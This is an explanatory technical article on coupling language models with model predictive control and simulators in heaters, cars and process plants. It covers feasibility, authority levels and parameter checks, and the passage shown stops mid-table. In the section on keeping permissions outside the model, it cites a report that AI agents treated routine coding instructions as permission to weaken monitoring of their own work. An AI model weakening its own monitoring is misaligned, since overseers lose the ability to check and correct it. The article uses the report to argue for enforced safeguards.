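# Language models paired with model predictive control and physics simulators in vehicles and process plants

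## How a language model, a controller and a simulator work together

Pairing a language model with model predictive control (MPC) lets a person direct a machine in ordinary words, while conventional software computes the machine's physical actions. The language model, which reads and writes text and sometimes images, turns the person's request into settings. The MPC controller then repeatedly predicts the near future of the plant, which is the physical system being controlled, such as a car, a heater or a chemical reactor. Each time, it optimizes a sequence of actions within limits and applies only the first. Some designs add a simulator, a program that computes how the plant would respond to a proposed action. Researchers have tried the pairing on simulated highways, model cars and laboratory heaters. Much of the design work is deciding which component has the final say over the plant's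 actions and which one checks those decisions.

*LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC* (Pershing, Stone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs a language model with model predictive control, built at Brigham Young University with a co-author from Takeda Pharmaceuticals. The system controls a bench device with two heaters and two temperature sensors, which stands in for pharmaceutical equipment. In one run, the operator typed a request to keep temperature 1 between 38 and 42 degrees and heater 1 between 20 and 70 per cent. The software added a log of recent process data to the request and passed both to Gemma 3 12B, a language model small enough to run on the team's own graphics card. A standing prompt described the process and listed the controller settings that could be changed.

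The reply contained four commands in JSON, a text format that programs can parse. They set lower and upper bounds for the temperature and for the heater. Such a message is a parameter update, a change to the controller's set points, weights, limits or operating mode. (A set point is the value a controlled quantity should reach or hold.) A short Python function extracted the commands and waited for the operator to type "y" or "n". After the "y", the commands went to the server that runs the controller. Every 5 seconds, the controller took in the measured temperatures, computed a series of future heater powers and sent the first of them to the heaters. New readings went back to the controller and were also logged as plain English sentences, so that the operator could ask the language model how the run had gone.

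Heater 1 stayed between 20 and 70 per cent throughout. Temperature 1 mostly stayed within its band but briefly rose above 42 degrees. The operator had phrased both parts of the request the same way, but the controller treated them differently because of how MPC formulates its problem.

### The problem the controller solves

At every step the controller solves an optimization problem. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives a general form, which in lighter notation has four parts:

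- **Cost.** Choose the inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimize ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + Φ(x(N)).
- **Prediction model.** x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)), starting from x(0), the latest estimate of the plant's state.
- **Limits.** Every x(i) lies in an allowed set X, and every u(i) in an allowed set U.
- **Ending.** The last state x(N) lies in a terminal set, a region where it is acceptable for the plan to stop.

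The state x describes the plant at one moment, for example by two temperatures, or by a position and a speed. The input u is what the controller can set, such as heater power, steering or acceleration. The function ℓ gives the penalty for each step, and Φ gives the penalty for the state at the end of the plan.

The controller's cost function usually combines several aims, and a weight sets how much each aim counts against the others. On the heater bench, the cost rises in proportion to how far the predicted temperature strays outside its band, with added penalties for using the heaters and for changing their power. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (Baumann, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost function with more terms for a one-tenth-scale car, with weights for distance from the reference path, heading error, speed error, and changes in steering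 and acceleration. The language model can rewrite those weights and several of the controller's limits.

N is the horizon, the number of steps the controller predicts ahead. Lee advises making it long enough to capture the important consequences of the first action; for a braking vehicle, that includes the time it needs to lose its speed. A longer horizon makes the optimization larger and slower to solve. The controller discards everything in the plan after u(0), because one step later it has a new measurement and solves the problem again. Using each new measurement this way makes MPC a form of feedback and lets it correct for disturbances that nobody predicted.

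### A heater, one step at a time

For example, a heater's temperature above ambient, x, might follow x(next) = 0.9x + 0.5u. At each step, the heater keeps nine-tenths of x and gains half a degree per unit of input u, which lies between 0 and 5. The set point is 20 and the horizon is one step, so the controller chooses u to minimize (x(next) − 20)².

From x = 15, with no input, x would fall to 13.5. Reaching 20 in one step would take u = 6.5 / 0.5 = 13, far above the cap, so the best allowed choice is u = 5, which gives x = 16. From x = 19.5, x would fall to 17.55 with no input, and u = 2.45 / 0.5 = 4.9 brings it to exactly 20. Starting from 15, the controller stays at the cap for six steps (16, 16.9, 17.71, 18.44, 19.10, 19.69), lowers u to about 4.57 on the seventh, and then holds x at 20 with u = 4.

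In a problem this small, clipping the ideal input to the cap gives the same answer as optimizing within the cap, but this is no longer true over a longer horizon. Lee points out that clipping a planned force changes the motion that the later predictions were based on, whereas an optimizer that includes the cap can start braking earlier.

Suppose a request to save energy adds the term 0.25u² to the cost function. From x = 19.5, the controller then picks u = 2.45 instead of 4.9, and over the following steps the temperature settles near 18.2, even though the set point is still 20 and every limit still holds. Changing one weight has shifted the temperature by almost two degrees, so a parameter update to a weight deserves as much scrutiny as one to a set point.

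### Limits, feasibility and what happens next

The cap on u is a hard limit, which no plan may break. A plan may break a soft limit but incurs a penalty, usually through a slack variable s ≥ 0 that measures the violation. Suppose the heater is at 15 and the next step requires at least 18. Full power (u = 5) reaches only 16, so the problem has no solution if the requirement is a hard limit. If it is a soft limit, the solution is u = 5 with s = 2.

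A control problem is feasible if some sequence of actions satisfies every hard limit. If no sequence does, the controller has no input to send. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) therefore softens its inequality limits and penalizes violations, which guarantees an input at every step. Pershing and colleagues' bench likewise used a soft temperature band but kept the heater bounds hard, which is why the temperature briefly rose above 42 degrees. Soft limits are often the right choice for comfort or product quality, but Lee warns that softening a collision limit changes what a feasible solution means.

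A control problem that is feasible at one step can become infeasible at the next. In Lee's example, a cart approaches a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop. It is 0.15 m from the edge of its safety margin, and its controller predicts only one step of 0.1 s. Under full braking the cart travels 0.09 m in that step and stays short of the edge, so the problem is feasible. At the next step 0.06 m remain, but the cart still moves at 0.8 m/s and would travel 0.07 m even under full braking, so no allowed action is left. A longer horizon would have forced the cart to slow down earlier, when it was farther away.

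Recursive feasibility means that if the control problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) shows how a terminal set can secure this. The designer chooses the set so that from any state inside it, some allowed input keeps the plant inside, and requires every plan to end there. One step later, the controller can drop the input it has just applied, keep the rest of the old plan, and append an input that keeps the plant in the set. The resulting plan may not be the best one, but it satisfies every limit, so the problem still has a solution.

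*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) states the guarantee only for a plant with no disturbances or modelling errors, and adds that suitable terminal sets are extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems. The formulation that Baumann and colleagues give for their car penalizes the final state but imposes no terminal set, so Fink's argument does not cover it.

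Lee's version of the argument also assumes fixed limits. This condition matters more when a language model is in the system, because a parameter update can change the limits between one step and the next. For example, the control problem for a heater resting at 20 is feasible until an update imposes a hard minimum of 22. The new limit applies at the first step, when full power can raise the heater only to 20.5, and reaching 22 would take five steps. A controller with a sound proof can therefore still fail on an update that is reasonable in itself.

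### What a simulator adds

The prediction model has to be simple because the solver evaluates it many times within each time step. Baumann and colleagues use a kinematic model, which relates speed, steering angle and path by geometry and ignores the forces on the tyres, so it cannot represent skidding. A simulator can include more physics because it only computes the response to one given sequence of actions and doesn't search for the best one.

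A simulator can also catch problems that a better cost function would miss. According to Lee's notes, predicted feasibility does not guarantee physical safety: a plan can satisfy every limit at the sampled instants and still break one between them, or fail because of model error, a poor state estimate or a delay. The simulator can run on a finer time grid, delay each command by a realistic amount and add noise to the sensor readings.

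In the heater example, a modest modelling error can hide the fact that a set point is unreachable. Suppose a draught raises the losses, so that the real plant keeps 85 per cent of its excess warmth each step instead of 90. The controller's model predicts that full power will bring the heater from 15 to 20 in seven steps, but the real plant can never rise above 2.5 / 0.15, or about 16.7. Replanning does not help, because the controller holds u at 5 and keeps predicting 17.5 for the next step while the measured value stays at 16.7. A simulator with the right loss rate would have exposed the problem before anyone sent the set point to the plant.

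Engineers can estimate the right loss rate from the plant's measurements. A simulator that they keep matched to one particular plant in this way is called a digital twin. In the example, two readings are enough. If the temperature moves from 15 to 15.25 during a step at full power, the loss factor is (15.25 − 2.5) / 15 = 0.85. Real plants have more unknowns and noisier sensors, but the same principle applies. Lee recommends monitoring the gap between predicted and measured state, which can indicate a bad model, a bad estimator or bad timing. A simulator that merely copies the controller's equations and coefficients is a poor check on the controller because it reproduces the controller's errors.

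Pershing and colleagues' bench has no separate simulator, and the operator entering "y" to approve the language model's reply is the only check before it reaches the controller. In a design with a simulator, the proposed settings can run on a simulated plant before they reach the real one.

### Why the work is divided this way

It would be simpler to let the language model set the heater itself. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) reports that language models given only a prompt can generate control actions directly and achieve viable control. Versions with access to historical data adapted better to changing objectives but could be more sensitive to constraints. The case for a separate controller therefore can't be that a language model is unable to do the job at all.

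Part of that case is numerical. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) reproduces a decision by Qwen-3 14B, a mid-sized open model, controlling a heater and a fan. The temperature was 25.93 degrees and the set point was 26.74, but the model's written reasoning gave both as 25.9 and treated them as equal. *LLMPC* (2025) samples plans from a language model and scores them with an explicit cost function. On a mass-and-spring task, its gap to exact MPC shrank from 8.21-fold to 1.3-fold as the number of sampled plans grew. A standard solver returns the exact optimum for such a problem without sampling. This part of the case is the most likely to weaken with time, because stronger language models will misread fewer numbers.

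Speed is one reason to keep the language model outside the inner control loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an inner loop that runs at millisecond rates while a language model revises the loop's parameters every few seconds or minutes. Between revisions, the controller keeps using the last values it received, so a late reply from the language model delays a change of settings without interrupting control.

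The reason most relevant to which component has authority is that MPC states its limits explicitly. A heater cap of 70 per cent is an inequality that an engineer can read and that the solver applies to every plan it accepts. If the same cap is written in a prompt, nothing in the way a language model produces text enforces it. Du and Chan add that identical prompts can yield different outputs and that a wrong output can look plausible. They offer a design template, not a theorem, for limiting the damage. Under this template, the whole system remains stable within a margin that grows with the language model's errors, provided that the inner loop tolerates bounded disturbances to its input and the errors stay bounded with known probability. They call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. The protection from MPC also has an obvious gap, because the solver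 enforces whatever limits are currently set, including any that the language model has just rewritten.

The language model lets operators make requests that the interface's designers did not anticipate. An operator in Pershing and colleagues' work complained that "heater 2 is jumping around too much". The model raised the penalty on changes in that heater's power from 0 to 10, and then to 20 when the operator asked for more. The heater ran more smoothly, but the temperatures took longer to settle. The operator got the same trade-off that an engineer who knows MPC would have made, without needing to know that the penalty existed.

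The language model can also take account of context that is hard to express in an equation. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a text description of the surrounding traffic and let it choose the lane, while MPC planned the motion within that lane. This simplifies the controller's problem, because the solver no longer has to search over lanes and trajectories at once. Baumann and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the car's behaviour over the last couple of seconds fits an instruction such as "Drive normally!". On 1,600 test cases, GPT-4o with written hints about normal speeds and distances was correct 92.5 per cent of the time, and a compressed 7-billion-parameter model that fits on the car was correct 87 per cent of the time. These error rates are low enough for the judgement to prompt a change of settings,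 but far too high for it to be the only safety check.

The language model's third contribution is to explain the controller's behavior. Pershing and colleagues found Gemma's accounts of controller performance accurate and useful when the log was thorough, and suggest that such summaries could support batch release and regulatory audits. However, a fluent explanation can still contradict the action it describes. In another decision from *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, GPT-4o's explanation was that the heater should be cut to zero, but the accompanying plan started with the heater at 0.50. Auditors would do better to rely on the controller's own record of inputs and limits as evidence, and use the language model's summary as a guide to that record.

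### Where the designs came from

Refineries and chemical plants have used MPC since the 1980s, but researchers first added language models to it in other fields. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reports that research combining control and language models accelerated in 2023. In September of that year, *ChatMPC* (Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii, 2023) described a simulated cleaning robot that responded to the instruction "Separate from the vase." A small language model sorted the sentence into one of four classes, and the software halved a parameter that governs how fast the robot may approach a vase. Other robotics groups used GPT-4 to write objectives and limits for robot arms, or reward functions for legged robots. Researchers also applied the idea to driving that year. LanguageMPC turned a language model's decisions into controller settings, and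 Wang and colleagues' lane-choosing system also reported infeasible choices back to the language model. In 2025, Baumann and colleagues ran the language model on board a physical scale-model car. By 2026 the approach had reached process control, where Pershing and colleagues applied it to two heaters.

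## Deciding what the language model may change

On the two-heater bench, requests for a calmer heater and for a higher heater cap reach the controller by the same route, but the second is much riskier. A calmer heater takes somewhat longer to settle, while a higher cap can let the plant reach a power that its engineers had ruled out. Designers therefore have to decide, for each setting, what the language model may write. The table shows how the request "use less energy" is handled at five levels of authority over the example heater from the previous section.

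| Authority | What the language model sends | What it cannot alter |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A suggestion that the operator lower the set point | Anything in the controller |
| Approved modes or set points | "Economy mode", or a set point of 18 instead of 20 | Weights, limits, model, measurements |
| Weights | A penalty of 0.25u² on heater power | Limits, model, measurements |
| Limits, or the data the controller sees | A lower heater cap, or an edited forecast | The solver |
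| Direct actions | The heater power itself, at every step | Limits in the hardware or in a later check |

### Advice and approved choices

A language model that only gives advice leaves every property of the controller intact, because it writes nothing to the controller. The heater bench works at this level when the operator asks how a run has gone, as do commercial control-room advisers. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, suggest that plants start at this level, with agents recommending responses to faults, flagging abnormal operation and helping with set-point changes before anyone trusts them to act on the plant. Bad advice can do harm only if an operator follows it.

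One level up, the language model picks from options that engineers have prepared, as in the lane-choosing system of Wang and colleagues. Engineers can test each option in advance, so the limits they set for an option hold while it is active. The weak point is switching between options. A car that is safe in either lane may not be safe if the model reverses its choice halfway through a lane change. Du and Chan note that researchers have barely analysed stability when a language model triggers the changes of mode.

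Set points give the language model more freedom than a menu, since it can write any number within a range. Rosenthal (2026) tested this in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, using a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into a light product at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, proposed a target composition for each product. A rule-based check rejected impossible values, such as a bottom product richer in the light component than the top one, and allowed two revisions. A rate limiter then smoothed the accepted targets before they reached an unchanged MPC controller.

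The results depended heavily on the task. When the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating point, the accumulated error was at most 36 per cent of the error under MPC alone (the upper end of the confidence interval). When the column only had to hold its targets against disturbances, the error was about 10 times larger than under MPC alone. The old targets were presumably still right, so changing them could only increase the error.

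Letting the language model change the set point usually leaves the controller's limits in force, because the set point normally appears only in the cost function. A poor set point can still make the controller perform badly. The limits are less secure in designs that centre the terminal set, where every plan must end, on the set point. Moving the set point then moves the terminal set too, and a large enough jump can leave the controller with no plan that reaches the set in time.

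### Weights

Rosenthal also found that no single set of weights suited the MPC controller under all operating conditions. The tuning that worked best at the normal operating point did badly away from it, and the best compromise still failed at low feed rates. This is the usual reason for changing weights during operation. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) describes a family of controllers in which a learned policy adjusts the weights while the model and the constraints stay fixed.

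Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, used a language model for the same task. A passenger in their simulated car can say "I am feeling dizzy", and the model outputs a new reference speed and six whole-number weights covering speed, lane-keeping, steering, acceleration and collision risk. It also describes the change in plain language, and the planner receives the new values only after the passenger agrees.

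The software limits the effect of those numbers. It divides each weight by the average of all six and multiplies the result by an expert-chosen nominal value. Setting all six to 10 therefore leaves every weight at its nominal value. A weight can rise to at most 10 / 2.5 = 4 times its nominal value, when it is set to 10 and the other five to 1, and can fall to about 0.12 times that value, when it is set to 1 and the others to 10. The language model cannot change a separate, very large penalty on any trajectory whose collision probability exceeds a threshold.

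If the controller enforces hard limits, changing the weights cannot make a forbidden plan acceptable or a feasible problem infeasible. It can invalidate the usual proof of stability, which relies on a final penalty Φ that matches the weights, so engineers have to recompute Φ or prove stability for the whole permitted range of weights. The car of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues has weaker protection. Its planner samples many possible trajectories and averages them, favouring those with lower penalties, and it gives collisions a large penalty instead of forbidding them. That penalty works as a barrier only while it outweighs everything else, so the protection also depends on the cap on the other weights.

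*LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a radio engineering paper, separates the roles more cleanly. A language model assigns each of several channels a weight for its importance, and a conventional algorithm divides the transmitter's power among them. The algorithm's last step projects the result onto the set of allocations that respect the total power limit, so the limit holds for any weights the language model produces. Because the algorithm enforces whatever limit it is using, someone other than the language model has to be responsible for that value.

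### Limits, and what the controller sees

In the notation of the previous section, an MPC proof establishes that the state stays in the allowed set X and the inputs stay in U, provided that the plant follows the model f, the controller knows the true state x(0), and the design is recursively feasible. The proof does not establish that X is safe. An engineer does that separately, for example by finding the power at which a heater's insulation starts to degrade and setting the cap below it. Both the proof and the engineer's justification for X belong in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe to operate.

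If the language model replaces X with a larger set X′, and the new problem is feasible and meets the other conditions, the proof still holds, but for X′. The solver finds a solution at every step and raises no alarm, even though nobody has shown that X′ is safe. Similarly, if the language model edits the prediction model or the measurements, the controller keeps its predictions within every limit, but those predictions don't match the real system. Any component allowed to change X, the prediction model or the measurements is therefore part of the safety case, however slowly it runs and however far it is from the actuators.

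Engineers would find it hard at present to supply evidence about the language model itself. Du and Chan explain that a language model can be confident and wrong, so engineers cannot infer its true error rate from its output probabilities, and that no general method yet bounds its errors. The practical alternative is to restrict what the model can write.

Some systems place very few restrictions on what the language model may change. *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) describes a tracked robot whose language model edits weights, smoothing factors and speed bounds to suit the ground ahead. Before applying an update, the software checks, for example, that the minimum speed is below the maximum and that the weight matrices still penalize every deviation. These checks reject invalid settings, but on their own they would accept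 a top speed far too high for a flight of stairs. Baumann and colleagues' scale-model car also has editable limits.

*LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) went further and let the language model edit the traffic data that the driving system's controller received. Every few seconds, GPT-3.5 read a text description of the scene, predicted a path for each vehicle, suggested a rough acceleration and steering angle, and chose weights from a pool that the researchers had prepared. It also marked each surrounding vehicle as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The software multiplied each vehicle's data by its mark before passing it to the controller, so the data for an irrelevant vehicle became a row of zeros.

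Letting the language model decide which vehicles are relevant helped in one scene, where it recognized that a left-turning car was waiting to give way and ordinary MPC failed to anticipate this. But the controller's collision protection is a term in the cost function, a weight w times the sum of (d − d̂)², where d is the distance to each vehicle and d̂ the desired distance. A car that is 6 metres too close should add 36w. If the language model wrongly marks that car as irrelevant, its penalty disappears, and the controller can return a plan through the space the car occupies because it has no hard limit on distance. The mistake also lasts until the language model's next reply. During the average delay of 2.5 seconds, a car travelling at 36 km/h covers 25 metres.

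In each of five kinds of simulated traffic, with 25 difficult scenes per kind, the system had as few collisions as the same MPC with fixed weights, or fewer. According to the text, it had no collisions, but the results table lists three in emergency obstacle avoidance, against eight for plain MPC. The mask probably didn't cause those three, because a rule skipped the masking step in emergencies to save time.

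Sha and colleagues also tested the permissions separately. At intersections without signals, plain MPC had an overall cost of 235.6. Letting the language model edit the traffic data reduced this to 218.5, while letting it choose weights and suggest actions reduced it to 167.8. Both together reduced it to 145.7. At roundabouts, editing the data alone made almost no difference (112.8 against 112.7). The edits included path predictions as well as the mask, so the mask's separate effect is unknown. Still, a designer could have kept most of the improvement without allowing data edits, which could hide a car from the controller.

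A much narrower use of language is to inform the controller's data. *LiFT-MPC* (Yi and Lestas, 2026) uses news about events such as power-station outages to correct the electricity prices that a battery controller expects. A numerical forecast remains the baseline. The correction is a weighted mix of patterns from past events, and the software updates the weights based on the cost of earlier errors. Since prices enter only the cost function, a wrong correction loses money but does not change any limits. The paper proves a bound on the loss in performance, but for a linear system with no limits on its states or inputs, whereas a real battery has limited capacity.

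### Letting limits tighten but never loosen

If the language model must be able to change limits, the controller can keep the engineer's limits in force by using the stricter of the engineer's value and the language model's. Suppose an engineer has capped a heater at 70 per cent. A requested cap of 90 per cent gives min(70, 90) = 70, and a requested cap of 60 per cent gives min(70, 60) = 60. Whatever the language model outputs, the controller can take only actions that the engineer's cap already allowed.

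The rule fails when the plant's safety depends on the actuator. Suppose the 70 per cent cap applies to a reactor's coolant valve, and the engineer set it to leave enough water for other equipment. The reaction releases 6.5 kW, and each per cent of valve opening removes 0.1 kW, so the valve must be 65 per cent open to hold the temperature. A request to save cooling water by capping the valve at 60 per cent passes the rule, because 60 is less than 70. The valve can then remove only 6 kW. If it takes 50 kJ to warm the reactor by one degree, the remaining 0.5 kW heats it by 0.6 degrees a minute, and faster as the reaction speeds up.

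Braking limits in vehicles have the same problem. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². If a passenger's request for gentle braking becomes a hard cap of 2 m/s², the tighter limit raises the stopping distance to 100 metres.

In both cases the rule permits nothing new, but it does not ensure that the actions still allowed are sufficient. Engineers can fix this by giving each limit a floor as well as a ceiling. The coolant cap could move between 70 per cent and the opening needed for the worst expected release of heat. Here that range is so narrow that engineers could take the cap off the list of editable settings with little loss. Limits on the state, such as a maximum reactor temperature, are better candidates for tightening than limits on a protective actuator, provided the software checks that the resulting optimisation problem is still feasible.

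Other settings need their own rules, because "stricter" has no obvious meaning for a set point or a weight. It does have one for traffic data, where designers could let a language model add a vehicle to the controller's list, such as one it expects to emerge from a side road, but not remove one that the sensors have detected. The drawback is that the car would drive more cautiously.

### Direct control

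At the highest level of authority, the language model sets the actuators itself. Rasheed and colleagues argue for this because conventional controllers take a lot of work to build and maintain. Specialists have to find a model, state the objectives and limits, and tune and test the controller. They have to repeat this work when equipment ages or when there is a new sensor or goal, and the finished controller doesn't use the system's manuals and logs. A language model can read those documents, accept a new objective in a sentence and give a reason for each command.

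One experiment tested the idea in a small acrylic greenhouse with a 100-watt heater, fans and a live plant. GPT-4o chose the heater power and switched the fan on or off. One version worked from the prompt alone, another could query a database of earlier experiments, and others could try actions on a predictive model first. All of them followed the target temperature. The version with the database and one with a neural-network predictor had the lowest errors. However, having a predictor changed the style of control more than its accuracy, and some versions with a predictor still oscillated near the target.

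Then the researchers told the model to put minimal fan use first and accurate temperature second. Fan use fell in every version. The prompt-only version behaved much as before, since it had already used the fan sparingly. The versions with predictors changed their behavior most, and their temperature control worsened most. When the target temperature dropped, they fell behind because they had given up the main means of cooling. This is the same problem as with the coolant valve, but here an instruction about priorities caused it.

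The logged decisions show how the language model can make errors. In one case, GPT-4o had to raise the temperature from 27 to 30 degrees and tried four heater settings on the predictor. Full power gave 30.08 degrees and 80 per cent gave 28.93. It chose 80 per cent, citing a risk of overshoot, and the log wrongly describes that setting as the one closest to 30. In another case, the greenhouse needed to warm by 2.6 degrees, and the model chose 75 per cent heat with the cooling fan on. It cited "historical data" for this choice, although the database query had never run. Rasheed and colleagues count it as an advantage that the log exposes such failures, but it does so only after the command has been sent. They call for hard safety checks around the model's output.

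Stronger models make fewer mistakes of this kind. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* compares five models on a similar enclosure. Qwen-3 14B had an average error of 0.086 degrees, and 0.098 when instructed to minimize heater use. Under the same instruction, Mistral 7B's error rose from below 1 degree to 6.5 degrees because it almost stopped heating and tried to control the temperature with the fan. The prompt ranked minimal heater use first and temperature second, so Mistral was following it literally. A conventional controller with a minimum temperature limit would have kept heating regardless of the priorities.

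When a language model commands actuators directly, usually the only guarantee left is that each command stays within its permitted range. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), a language model commands four zone dampers, an outdoor-air damper, a chilled-water valve and a fan in a simulated building, and software clips each command to its range. The paper acknowledges that clipping does not guarantee comfort, ventilation, stability or low energy use, all of which depend on how the seven commands combine. Low average error doesn't guarantee them either. A better language model issues bad combinations less often, but only a check on the combined commands can rule them out.

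### Does tighter coupling mean weaker guarantees?

The survey by Du and Chan, published in September 2026, arranges this field along a similar scale. It names four pathways by which a language model can enter a control system, in order of increasing closeness to the fast loop:

- **Interpreter or estimator.** The model turns text, logs and other context into a goal or an estimate of the plant's state.
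- **Supervisor.** The model sets references, constraints, gains, modes or thresholds for a conventional controller.
- **Planner or coordinator.** The model breaks a task into steps or coordinates several machines.
- **In-loop policy.** The model issues control actions.

The survey then groups the literature into three categories. In Category A, the language model works offline, for instance by writing controller code, and engineers verify its output before it is used on the plant. In Category B, it adjusts a running controller that keeps the inner loop stable. In Category C, it determines the actions, and only external checks offer protection. The survey's main conclusion from this grouping is that guarantees weaken as the language model is coupled more tightly to the fast loop.

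The claim describes existing systems fairly well. Code that engineers verify in advance comes with stronger assurances than a greenhouse run by GPT-4o, which the survey lists under "no guarantees". The claim has less support as a general law. Du and Chan define the categories partly by the guarantee that remains, so a decline from A to C is built into the scheme. They illustrate the trend across role, speed and guarantee with only three systems.

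LanguageMPC fits the survey's categories poorly. The survey places it in Category B, where the controller keeps its guarantees, but the language model marks vehicles as relevant or irrelevant, and one wrong mark can switch off the protection against a particular car. Such marking is interpretation, which belongs to the pathway farthest from the fast loop and supposedly the easiest to certify. The supervisor pathway has a related problem because it groups references with constraints. Both are equally close to the loop, but a bad constraint replaces the hard limits, while a bad reference leaves them in place.

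The survey's discussion of future designs contains the best argument against its own rule. It allows that a language model could sit inside the fast loop if a certified safety filter, a component that changes or blocks unsafe commands, checked everything the model did. The safety guarantee would then depend on the filter. For example, a language model that drives a heater directly but cannot alter its cut-out is more tightly coupled than one that occasionally edits the heater's cap, yet the plant is better protected. Coupling matters for other reasons, mainly speed, but for safety it is more useful to ask whether the language model can change anything that the guarantee depends on.

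### Operator agents behind fixed priorities

A recent process-control design puts language models inside the feedback loops and limits them by giving each a narrow job and combining their requests by simple rules. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, start from a method that plants use alongside or instead of MPC. It links simple feedback loops, each responsible for one measured quantity, through selectors that pass on the smallest or largest of several requests. They assign one language-model agent to each loop. Each agent is given only its quantity, set point, priority and the kind of selector it feeds. An orchestrator applies the selectors.

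The test case is the ventilation of a dairy barn, which shows why the order of the selectors matters. On a freezing day, the loop that protects the cows from cold might limit the fan speed to 20 per cent, while the loop that keeps carbon dioxide down requires at least 40. If a minimum selector comes first and a maximum selector after it, the fan runs at 40 per cent, so air quality takes priority. An engineer chose that order in advance, and the agents cannot override it. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model running offline on a consumer graphics card, filled the operator roles over four simulated days, acting every five minutes and recording a reason for each decision.

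Nogueira and Skogestad state that, as a result, the orchestrator resolves every conflict between constraints deterministically, whatever the language models produce. The value it selects can still be wrong. If the carbon-dioxide agent misjudges the air and asks for 10 per cent, the selector has only bad requests to choose from, whereas a conventional loop would keep raising its request as the reading climbed. The researchers also tried a version in which Claude, a larger language model, acts as orchestrator at a slower pace. Conflicts are resolved deterministically in the version with fixed rules, but the same would be true of this one only if ordinary software held Claude to those rules.

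Rosenthal contrasts this approach with the one used for the distillation column, where the language model is allowed to change more and a simulation tests each proposal before it takes effect. Fixed priorities are simple to inspect and need no plant model, but they protect only against conflicts the engineer foresaw.

### Keeping permissions outside the model

These bounds hold only if the language model cannot change them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. A control system therefore has to enforce write permissions outside the language model. In practice, the server that receives parameter updates holds a list of editable settings, with a range and a permitted direction of change for each,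 and rejects all other updates. The language model's account has no permission to edit that list, the checking code or the log.

Stating a range in the prompt is no substitute for checking it in code. The driving system of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues defines each weight as a whole number from 1 to 10, but the prompt printed in the paper asks for numbers from 0 to 10. A language model that followed the prompt exactly could set the collision weight to 0, which would remove the ordinary penalty on collision risk and leave only the large penalty that applies above the threshold. One line of code that rejects a zero would prevent this.

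The receiving software also needs a rule for replies that never arrive or make no sense. The power-allocation system sets negative weights to zero, uses equal weights if no positive ones remain, and keeps the last valid settings if the language model fails. Keeping the last settings is a sensible default for a radio, but on a reactor the last valid cap on the coolant valve may have been set for cooler weather. The engineer therefore has to choose the fallback values as carefully as the limits.

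## Translating a request into targets, weights and limits

A list of editable settings limits what the language model may change in the controller. The model still has to determine which settings a request like "make it respond faster" refers to and what values they should take. Many of its mistakes are correctly formatted updates that don't match the request.

### From a sentence to a parameter update

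The process starts with a prompt that describes the controller. For the two-heater bench, Pershing and colleagues' prompt assigns the language model the role of a control engineer's assistant, sets rules for formatting its answer, and describes each setting, its effect and the command that changes it. For their scale-model car, Baumann and colleagues also include the cost function as code, which shows the exact term each weight multiplies.

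The car's list of settings contains five weights and six limits on speed, acceleration, sideways acceleration and distance from the track's edge. Each entry has a name, a minimum, a maximum, a default and a one-line description. The list also includes a warning in capitals against new names. The bench's list includes the heater bounds, penalties on heater power and changes in it, the edges of the temperature band, the weight on leaving it, and a time constant that sets how gradually the target moves.

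The program that extracts the new values from the model's reply should check them against the listed limits before passing them on. These checks are reliable only if the limits are correct. In the car's printed list, the speed-tracking weight has a maximum of 2 and a default of 10, presumably because two numbers were swapped. Software that enforced the list as printed would reject the default.

Checking each value separately also misses contradictions between values. One sample reply to "Reverse the car!" fixes both the minimum and the maximum speed at −1 m/s. It also sets dv_max, apparently the upper limit on the rate of change of speed, to −1. No plan could satisfy both limits, because the speed would have to stay constant and keep falling. The same reply restricts changes in steering angle to between −5 and 0, which would let the wheels turn in only one direction. Five of the names in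 the reply, including dv_max, don't appear in the printed list, perhaps because the researchers used more than one version of the formulation.

Finally, the software has to apply all the new values together, between two control steps. The car's default speed limits are 1 and 5 m/s, and an update that tells it to reverse might change them to −2 and −1. If the software wrote the new maximum first, the controller would briefly have a minimum of 1 and a maximum of −1.

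### Four requests to a heater controller

Pershing and colleagues tried four kinds of request with Gemma 3 12B, each at the start of a new run. For comparison, the default tuning overshot a new set point by 2 to 3 degrees.

| Request | Settings the model changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 faster, temperature 2 slower | Time constant from 30 s to 5 s for temperature 1, and to 60 s for temperature 2 | Temperature 1 rose quickly and overshot by about 3 °C; temperature 2 rose smoothly with less overshoot |
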